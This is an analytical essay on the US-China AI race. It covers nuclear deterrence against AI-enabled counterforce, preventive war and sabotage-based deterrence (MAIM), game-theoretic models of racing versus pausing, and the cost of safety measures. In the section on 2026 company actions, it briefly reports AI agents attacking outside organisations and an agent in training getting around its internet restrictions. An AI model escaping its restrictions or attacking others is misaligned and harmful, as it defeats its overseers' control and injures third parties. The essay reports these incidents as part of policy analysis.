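Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and a far smaller economy than any of them. In an earlier age it would have needed a powerful ally to survive, but now its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. It has kept building more of them despite America's much larger arsenal.

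Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. Even a country whose economy had grown tenfold thanks to AI therefore couldn't simply dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival that had fallen behind in AI.

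The leader could escape this only by destroying nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or shooting down nearly all of those the rival launched. To see how hard that is, suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
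| 95% | 15 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

An attack with a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon would still leave enough weapons, on average, to destroy three cities. In reality, successes and failures would cluster. The attacker might miss one submarine carrying many warheads, or disable dozens of missiles at once by hacking a system they share.

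### Could AI find the weapons or stop them?

Land-based missiles in silos are easy to find, so deterrence relies heavily on submarines and on launchers that move by road. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the technology would have advanced by a century. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but detection technology would already be fifty years ahead of what its designers had expected it to face at retirement. OpenAI offers this as a scenario, not a forecast, and extra research can't make a submarine louder than the background noise of the sea. But the scenario gives planners who buy equipment meant to last for decades reason to worry.

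AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a lead in AI could threaten deterrence more by making sensors cheaper than by making them better. By the mid-2030s, it suggests, AI might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leader could then quickly build a vast system for detecting and striking nuclear forces, and a country with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. Pimpale makes a similar argument in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* He holds that a successful strike would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines at the same time.

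Fearon answers that a threatened country has many countermeasures, some of them crude and cheap:

- It can build decoys, which multiply the number of targets an attacker has to check.
- It can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks and give crews printed tables of random codes.
- If the oceans became transparent, it could put missile submarines in lakes. A colleague suggested Lake Superior for the United States, Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China.
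- It can hide weapons on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the enemy's own territory.

He thinks missile defence is even harder than a first strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the sensors. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled in a shipping container, and governments have never managed to keep out drugs. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances.

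Fearon also doubts that any leader could trust a plan for a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work together on the first attempt, against an enemy trying to deceive them. Nobody can rehearse the real attack against the real target, a point that also comes up in an interview by Rodriguez. An AI system might put the chance of success at 99%, but its owners would have no past attempts to check that figure against.

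Even superintelligence might not bring military dominance at first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers a swarm of miniature drones that set off small explosions to block an enemy's missile launchers. The attack would probably miss some launchers, and dozens of warheads might remain ready for retaliation.

Much of this disagreement is about relative costs. Suppose the leader pays $10 million to find and check each possible launcher, while the follower pays $1 million for a decoy. Hiding is ten times cheaper than finding. If AI cuts the leader's costs tenfold and does nothing for the follower, hiding loses its advantage. But if the follower's own AI can cut the cost of decoys fivefold, hiding is again five times cheaper. A follower six months behind will probably keep up in this contest, while one many years behind may not.

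Fearon is more convincing about missile defence, and about countries that have time to react, than about a follower with a small arsenal and little industry. Some of his countermeasures are frightening. A missile that needs no further contact after launch is hard to hack but impossible to recall, and a bomb hidden in a foreign city could be stolen. He accepts that restoring deterrence could be costly and dangerous, and claims only that a determined nuclear power could do it.

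The country ahead in AI could benefit from its lead without escaping retaliation completely. If it expected to lose three cities instead of a hundred, it might take more risks in a crisis over Taiwan, and its rival might back down. Fearon recognises that such partial improvements are possible, but thinks few leaders would start a nuclear war because of them. He worries more that in a crisis each side would fear the other was about to strike.

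If deterrence holds, the earlier example in which the winner gets 60 and the loser nothing doesn't fit the United States and China. Either could lose the contest and keep its independence, so F, the value of coming second, stays well above zero. Lawfare also argues that if AGI does undermine nuclear deterrence, it threatens international security whoever wins. The winner might still suffer less than the loser, but it would have to get through a period in which its rival knew that its own nuclear weapons would soon be useless.

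Fearon expects AI's more serious dangers to come from small groups and individuals, who might use it to make biological or chemical weapons or to spread distrust. A lead over China would not protect the United States from a pathogen that someone built with an open model. The two governments share an interest in preventing such misuse, as they did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but AI is much harder to police because of its civilian uses.

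### Why a rival might strike first

A country that is behind in AI and doubts that its deterrent will survive has a reason to act while it still can. Economists and political scientists study this problem using bargaining theory, including Fearon's influential 1995 work.

Suppose two countries, a leader in AI and a follower, dispute something worth 100 to each. The follower has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting now is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to the follower. If it waits until the leader has put its AI to military use, its chance of winning falls to 20%, and fighting is worth only 10.

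The leader doesn't want a war today either. It would also get 40 from one, and the fighting would waste 20 in total, so both countries would prefer any split that gave each more than 40. But once the leader is stronger, it can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it has no reason to leave the follower more than 30 and could perhaps leave it only 10. The leader could promise the follower 45, which both would prefer to fighting, but the follower knows that the leader will later want to break the promise. The follower therefore prefers to fight now, unless the leader can bind itself to the promise or hand over enough in advance, in a form it can't take back.

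More generally, peace is at risk when the follower's chances of winning fall by more than both sides together would lose by fighting. Here the chances fall by 30 points, and the combined losses from fighting are 20. A slower change is easier to manage. If the follower's chances fell by only three points a year, the leader would have time to compensate the follower for each drop before the next one.

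This is a reason to doubt part of Sarah Kreps's argument in her chapter of the RAND collection. She thinks that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Openness would help because states could stop guessing, but speed could turn a gradual loss of power into a sudden one.

Nuclear weapons make preventive war much less attractive by making it more destructive. If the damage to the follower would be 60, fighting now would be worth −10 to it, which is worse than accepting nothing. So nuclear weapons, which protect a follower from the leader, also help protect the leader from preventive war. They protect it less from sabotage, which a follower may think is too small to start a nuclear war.

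A follower might also strike because of a mistaken belief. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND emphasises that leaders act on what they expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. If Beijing wrongly concluded that American AI was about to find all its submarines, Fearon's countermeasures would reassure Beijing only if it believed they would work. Rendall and colleagues note that a government losing ground might also let AI decide when to launch, much as the Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with its "dead hand" system.

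Stokes considers the United States as the country that might strike first, a role Americans usually imagine for China. He asks what Washington should do if China were about to reach AGI first. His options are diplomacy, a faster American programme, espionage, stealing the Chinese technology, cyberattacks and, last, military force. The last option led to headlines such as the one on Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. A Chinese strategist, whose country is behind today, could draw up the same list.

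Governments would find it hard to know when to use any of these options. Spies, like treaty inspectors, would struggle to tell a secret project from commercial AI, and Stokes thinks AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is within a year of a decisive breakthrough, and that spies would detect a real one 80% of the time but raise a false alarm 20% of the time when there was none. An alarm would then be correct only about 17% of the time, so a government that attacked because of one would usually start a war over a false alarm.

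### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, think governments could use this urge to attack to keep the peace. In 2025 they proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to make the bid. The three believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

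Data centres are vulnerable. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. But attacking American companies' data centres in the Gulf is very different from attacking those in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

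The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival has attacked anyone, while the evidence is still ambiguous. If it waits for proof, the rival's AI project may succeed first.

A RAND researcher makes several of these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Neither country could trust its intelligence about the other's progress enough to start a war. There is also no obvious point at which an attack would be justified, because companies release better models every few months and no particular model marks the start of a bid for dominance.

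Defenders of MAIM could answer that a saboteur doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets. Corrupting one important training run, or persuading an engineer to do it, might delay a project by months. That is believable, but a delay is useful only if the saboteur can catch up during it or repeat the attack. The victim would improve its security after each attack and might retaliate. If the attack were covert, the victim might also blame the wrong country.

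AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* offers a broader defence, arguing that superintelligence gives states a reason to fight whether or not anyone designs a policy around it, because no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. If this is right, governments can choose only whether sabotage has agreed limits. The argument supports talks about those limits, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage more credible.

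RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* describes a worse possible outcome. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. So they damage each other's projects, whereas under MAIM the fear of sabotage is supposed to make states hold back. The two countries play only once in this model, so neither can build trust or punish the other later. RAND then considers repeated play.

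The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* rejects the nuclear comparison for a different reason. If the first country to build AGI gained a nearly permanent advantage, each rival would hurry to deploy its own system first. Sabotage would be another way to gain time, and the threat of it would give a project's managers more reason to hurry.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making AI systems harder to disable. They take the idea from the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive an attack gave both sides less reason to launch one. The United States could keep developing AI without threatening Chinese data centres, and a Chinese saboteur would gain little by attacking American ones. This avoids the problem of choosing when to strike, but a rival that was behind might see more reason to act before the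 defences were finished, because nobody could sabotage the project afterwards.

### A bigger prize invites more resistance

All of these responses become more likely as the prize grows, because the rival has more to lose. People who multiply the size of the prize by the chance of winning it usually leave out this effect.

Suppose leading in AI would be worth 60 to a country, but trying to lead carries a 5% chance that its rival attacks, which would leave the country 200 worse off and without the prize. Trying to lead is then worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 200 = 47. If more powerful AI doubles the prize to 120 but also frightens the rival, raising the chance of an attack to 30%, trying to lead is worth only 24. The larger prize makes trying to lead more valuable only if the chance of an attack stays below about 23%. At 10%, for example, trying to lead is worth 88.

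Nobody knows how fast the chance of an attack would rise, but the leader can influence it. Much depends on whether the rival thinks it could tolerate second place. If China is confident that its nuclear weapons will survive, an American lead threatens its income and influence but not its independence, and China has much less reason to gamble on attacking American data centres.

An American government that wants a long lead without a war therefore has a reason to let China keep a secure nuclear force, and perhaps to say publicly that it won't try to track every Chinese submarine. Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump ordered in 2025, would make China's nuclear force seem less secure if Beijing came to believe that AI could make the shield work. With such restraint, the United States would give up much of the coercive power that some advocates of winning hope to gain.

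## Does a bigger prize make competitors accept more risk?

A bigger prize could also make a country more careless with its own AI. If coming second becomes worse, rival governments each have more reason to let their companies skip tests that slow them down. Researchers have studied this temptation with mathematical models for more than a decade. The models can't predict how likely a disaster is, because the researchers choose most of the numbers, but they can help identify which kinds of prize would make rivals reckless.

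### How a close rival limits caution

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose s = 0.7, there is a 70% chance its AI works as intended and a 30% chance of disaster.

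Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", the loss a team suffers if its rival succeeds instead. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The name is slightly misleading, because a team could lose a lot from a rival's success without hating the rival. In effect, e is L − F, the value of winning safely, measured on the scale from disaster (0) to the team's own success (1).

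Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1.

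| Leader's safety level | e = 0.4 | e = 0.8 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| Lead of 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Lead of 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A lead of 0.2 means that the follower could draw level by accepting an extra 20 percentage points of disaster risk. With that lead, raising e from 0.4 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

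The same formula supports the argument for gaining a lead in order to go carefully. At e = 0.4, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 removes the danger completely. But a policy that lengthens the lead can also raise e. If chip controls increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but convinced both governments that second place meant subjugation, raising e from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38.

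Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals can raise the risk of disaster. When e is 1 and two teams' capabilities could each be anything from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, while one that knows nothing has less reason to. More teams usually make things worse. If no team knows any capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%.

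### When a bigger prize raises e

The model has no separate number for the size of the prize because a team's own success always counts as 1. To see what a bigger prize does, we can calculate e by dividing the difference between the winner's and loser's benefits by the difference between the winner's benefit and the value of a disaster. In this table, a disaster destroys 100 worth of what each country already has, and the leader is ahead by 0.2.

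| What AI gives the winner and the loser | e | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 90 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1,000 and 900 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 60 and 0 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 120 and 0 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 600 and 0 | 0.86 | 0.23 |

Doubling the prize raises the chance of disaster from 47% to 63% when the loser gets nothing, but even a tenfold increase doesn't make the leader careless if the loser still gets most of the benefits.

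That assumes the disaster stays equally bad. If AI powerful enough to double the prize from 60 to 120 also doubled the harm from a disaster to 200, e would stay at 0.38. But a disaster that would already kill everyone can't get much worse for the people alive today, so a government that already fears extinction would be more tempted as the prize grows, though it might still consider the prize small compared with the danger.

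### Pausing or racing

In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries have a simpler choice, and a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. Each country either pauses, which they treat as safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins. They take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, so it is an informed guess. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to each country, so if C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

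Depending on these numbers and on how far ahead one country is, the rivals end up in one of four strategic worlds:

- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears losing more than it fears a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.

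Suppose two countries are level, and a country that races has a 90% chance of beating one that pauses. If W = 1 and both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or 0.765 − 0.135C. Racing alone is therefore worth more than pausing only if C is below about 2.0.

If W = 0.7, the loser gets 0.3. Pausing together is worth 0.65 and racing alone is worth 0.795 − 0.135C, so racing alone is better only if C is below about 1.1. When the winner's advantage is smaller, countries can pause together even if they are less afraid of catastrophe.

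A bigger prize can lead countries to race instead of pausing, because it lowers C, the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the value of winning. Suppose W = 1 and a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, so C = 3. The countries can then sustain a pause. If the prize doubles and the catastrophe stays the same, C falls to 1.5 and racing becomes worthwhile.

Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. A country that does so reduces its chance of winning from 50% to 10%, but reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, because the racing country will probably win. It should pause only if C is above about 22 when W = 1, or above about 15 when W = 0.7. When W = 1 and C is between roughly 2 and 22, level countries are in the world of Trust, which is much like the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Someone who considers extinction a thousand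 times worse than losing should pause whatever the rival does, but few governments seem to reason that way.

These results assume that both countries are equally careful. Suppose instead that each believes its own racing carries a 15% risk and its rival's carries 30%, though they can't both be right. A country that paused alone would then face a 27% risk of catastrophe by its own estimate, compared with 22.5% if it raced, so it would not pause alone however much it feared catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "Saviour's Trap" for a similar problem, in which a difference in safety investment gives one side an extra reason to be first.

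Roussel and colleagues are hopeful about a pause because they think people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. These are good evidence of growing concern among researchers and voters, but weaker evidence about the current American government, since Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, when he returned to office. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium.

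### A follower with little to lose

A clear lead might seem to solve the problem by giving the leader room to pause, but it also makes the follower less willing to pause. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both countries did the same thing, and that the follower could make the odds even by racing while the leader paused. With W = 1, the results of Roussel and colleagues' model depend heavily on C:

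| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Countries are level | One country is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | Both race |
| 4 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |

At C = 5, the lead makes both countries safer because the leader can pause without having to trust the follower, but at C = 3 it makes a pause impossible. The follower would have only a 10% chance of winning if both paused, so it would rather gamble by racing, and the leader then does better by racing too.

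*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a similar result in a model where two countries, a leader and a follower, keep learning and can wait until a technology is safer. The follower waits if the two are only moderately hostile, or if it is too weak to win by cutting corners. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand. In that case, the risk to both may fall if the follower catches up, because it can compete without gambling as much.

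This complicates Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months. A very long lead might persuade China to stop trying to be first, while a moderate one could leave it desperate but still able to win. Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that anyone should help the follower. They think reducing hostility may be better, because in their model hostility never makes a disaster less likely and often makes one more likely.

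Safety research can also backfire in this model. If a dangerous technology becomes slightly safer, a country that had avoided it because of the risk may start using it. In one example, neither country uses its most powerful version at first if each attempt carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but both do if the risk is below 17%. Lowering the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely. Larger improvements help, and so do small ones once both countries are using the technology.

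A leader could use its safety knowledge to negotiate. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This is much like the nuclear bargain that Aschenbrenner takes as his precedent. A bigger prize makes such a pact harder to achieve, because when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

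### Whether restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the incentive to race. The first country to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss. A country that doesn't accelerate has a chance x of beating one that does, so a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting the loss. If this gain is larger than the loss, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, they can both hold back as long as each expects the other to.

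If x is 0.1, the temptation is 4 when AI gives the leader 100 and the follower 90, and 24 when it gives them 60 and 0. With a shared cost of 15, only the second case is a prisoner's dilemma. If AI became ten times as valuable but spread so easily that the two got 1,000 and 995, the temptation would fall to 2.

The results are less convincing when the prize grows in proportion, because in this model the winner collects its prize even after a catastrophe. With 1,000 for the leader and 900 for the follower, the temptation to accelerate alone is 40, so the countries seem to face a prisoner's dilemma. If acceleration carried a 15% risk of destroying the prize as well, accelerating alone would be worth about 827 and mutual restraint 950, so the temptation would disappear.

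Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives. In the case with a temptation of 24 and a shared cost of 15, accelerating gains a country 9 when AGI arrives. To make up for that, restraint has to earn the country more each year in the meantime than accelerating alone would. It has to earn only 1 more a year if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, but 9 more if the chance is 50%. So a prize that seems close is more tempting than a distant one of the same size. But when the shared cost is larger than the temptation, a nearer AGI strengthens the case for restraint.

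Companies that accelerate usually earn more in the meantime because they have better models to sell, so money alone probably won't sustain restraint. Countries could also threaten to accelerate if a rival does. This threat works best when they expect many more years of competition, and poorly when one side thinks it can win before the other responds. According to RAND's study of equilibrium strategies, dangers that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

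*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, disputes the assumption that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. People who say "if we don't build it, they will" often make this assumption without checking it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety improves steadily, and whenever the most capable model is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The companies race if the danger is low, but racing isn't stable if it is high. At levels in between, they might race or slow to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.

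Suppose racing would make two competing companies' profits grow by 20% a year, while keeping to the pace of safety research would cut that to 10%. Both would be better off at the slower pace if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10% a year. If they counted the harm to everyone else as well as their own lost profits, they would slow down at a lower level of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company with hidden internal models can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that knowledge is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to each other later. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond when a rival speeds up, and the American and Chinese governments are more like those companies. Learning that a rival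 is close behind could still frighten either government, but without inspections neither could have much confidence in an agreement.

Companies go too fast partly because of the prize and partly because outsiders bear most of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two causes. If full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for leadership first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing companies and companies that follow a common rule. If the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. But these shares depend on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

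Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published every advance immediately, because none could get ahead. Publishing would remove American companies' temptation to race each other, but it would also give Chinese companies and criminals the same advances.

### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The leader behaves similarly in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team with a small lead can't be very cautious without losing that lead. The change also suggests that a company may not keep a promise to pause when it is under pressure from a close rival.

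Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year, after their AI agents attacked outside organisations. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had halted the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions.

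In these models, a country or company that races accepts the risk, so the pauses don't fit the models perfectly. One explanation is that a company that causes a smaller accident loses customers and faces investigations, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. The August pauses were also short and partial, and they happened at about the same time, so neither company lost much ground to the other. They are good evidence that companies will slow down after accidents they have had, but much weaker evidence that a company would give up a lead to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened.

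On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the industry to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

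Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to admit outside evaluators, which Altman said OpenAI would match. Neither company promised to slow down unless others did. We would expect this from companies in the world of Trust, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone else to slow down, so we can't tell from their statements which situation they are in. A commitment that outsiders could verify, with penalties for cheating, would be better evidence.

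The White House didn't take up the call for a slower pace. Ten days after the essay appeared, Trump promised the UN that he would not rein in the technology. Gan points out that the accord Trump signed with six companies a week later provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Audits could still make each model less dangerous, but they don't change the contest.

Anthropic wants both a large lead over China and slower progress at the AI frontier. Whether it can have both depends largely on how far safety measures shrink the lead.

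### How much lead safety measures cost

Most safety rules that American legislators have seriously considered would cost very little, according to Scott Alexander's rough estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The rules he examines require companies to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. He guesses that the tests might cost a company $25 million, while training a future frontier model might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that delays and extra staff would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for outside audits and for devices that track the location of chips.

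If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's, rules that raised costs by 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, which implies that the rules would shorten the US lead by about three to six days. Even if they raised costs by 10%, the lead would shrink by only 15 to 30 days.

By the same reckoning, selling China advanced chips would reduce the American lead far more than safety tests would. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection for 2026 in which large chip exports would cut the American advantage in new compute from about 30-fold to 1.7-fold. That would be equivalent to losing 15 to 30 months of lead, although the effect would take time because China would have to install and use the chips. It is therefore inconsistent to oppose safety tests because they help China while supporting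 these chip sales, which would help it more.

Slowing development itself is much more expensive than testing. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has suggested four ways to do it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with the simplest, a temporary ban on improving the best models, including those a company uses only internally. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes the others:

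- reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%
- making companies do their AI research with models that are nine months old
- limiting each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example to 1% a month

A limit of 1% a month would allow a company about a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe over 30 months. Enforcing the limit would also require assessors who could measure the risk, which nobody can yet do reliably.

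Gan calculates how long a lab would need to meet roughly this limit. At full speed, the lab would take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the lab devoted all its compute to safety, each halving would take about three months, and the whole effort would take about 17 months.

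The lab could do only safety research for several months, then advance on its original schedule while continuing that research. It would reach every milestone late by the same number of months. Its compute would quadruple in a year, so after a one-year delay it could advance at the original pace with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving more for safety research. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the cheapest plan of this kind delays development by 7.5 months and costs customers about 4% of the value of five years of AI services. If research is much less productive, a plan with a one-year delay could still reduce the chance of catastrophe to 8%, at a cost of 13% of that value.

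If productivity is below about 57% of the assumed level, however, no plan can meet the risk limit with a delay of a year or less. Gan took the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

| Measure | Approximate cost in lead |
|---|---|
| Testing, reporting and audits (2% of training costs) | 3 to 6 days |
| A complete two-week halt | Up to 2 weeks |
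| Gan's cheapest plan | 7.5 months |
| Gan's plan with less productive safety research | 12 months |
| Selling China large numbers of advanced chips | 15 to 30 months |

The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's current lead at four to eight months, but thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Both estimates can hold if the rival is partly copying the leader, because it would then have less to copy. If catching up would take about a year, the United States could carry out Gan's shortest plan alone but would keep only a few months' lead, while the 12-month plan would use up the whole lead.

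Amodei thinks slowing down could give safety researchers another year or two to work. The United States might be able to slow down alone for one year if the estimate of its lead is correct, but a second year would require either a longer lead or China's agreement to slow down too. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Neither country can expect a lead long enough for that, so both would have to keep an agreement for well over a decade.

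## How much does it matter who wins?

A country that slows down to be careful lets its rival catch up, so it needs to know roughly how bad that would be. So far, the value of winning has meant its value to the winner, but the rest of the world may see it differently. Two generals fighting over a throne both have much to gain, but their subjects may hardly care which one wins. If the American and Chinese governments would use AI in much the same way, or if neither could control it, then which of them won would matter little to the world, however much it mattered to them.

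Suppose the outcome is worth 100 to the world if the leading country's government answers to courts and voters, 40 if it answers to nobody, and 0 if people lose control of AI. Assume that China's government answers to nobody and that both countries have the same chance p of losing control. Let q be the chance that American checks fail and the US government answers to nobody either. An American win is then worth, on average, (1 − p) × (1 − q) × 60 more to the world than a Chinese one.

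| Chance of losing control (p) | Chance that American checks fail (q) | World's gain from an American win |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60 |
| 10% | 20% | 43 |
| 10% | 80% | 11 |
| 50% | 50% | 15 |
| 90% | 20% | 5 |

The 60 is as uncertain as the other numbers. If an unchecked leader would mostly leave other countries alone, so that the world got 90 instead of 40, every figure in the last column would fall to a sixth of its present value. Carelessness also matters. If China's chance of losing control were 20% and America's stayed at 10%, the second row would rise from 43 to 47.

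### Surveillance and repression

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic expect AI to free dictators from depending on soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Existing models could do some of the surveillance. Suppose a government wanted to check five conversations a day for each of a billion people. If each censor could read 200 a day, the job would take 25 million censors. If conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, a model would have to read 5 trillion tokens a day. That would cost about $3.2 billion a year at the price that CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The volume, 35 trillion tokens a week, is also realistic. One DeepSeek model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in a week in October on OpenRouter, a platform for developers, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*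 (2026).

A government still has to act on what the model finds. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, it would raise 500,000 false alarms a day, more than most police forces could investigate.

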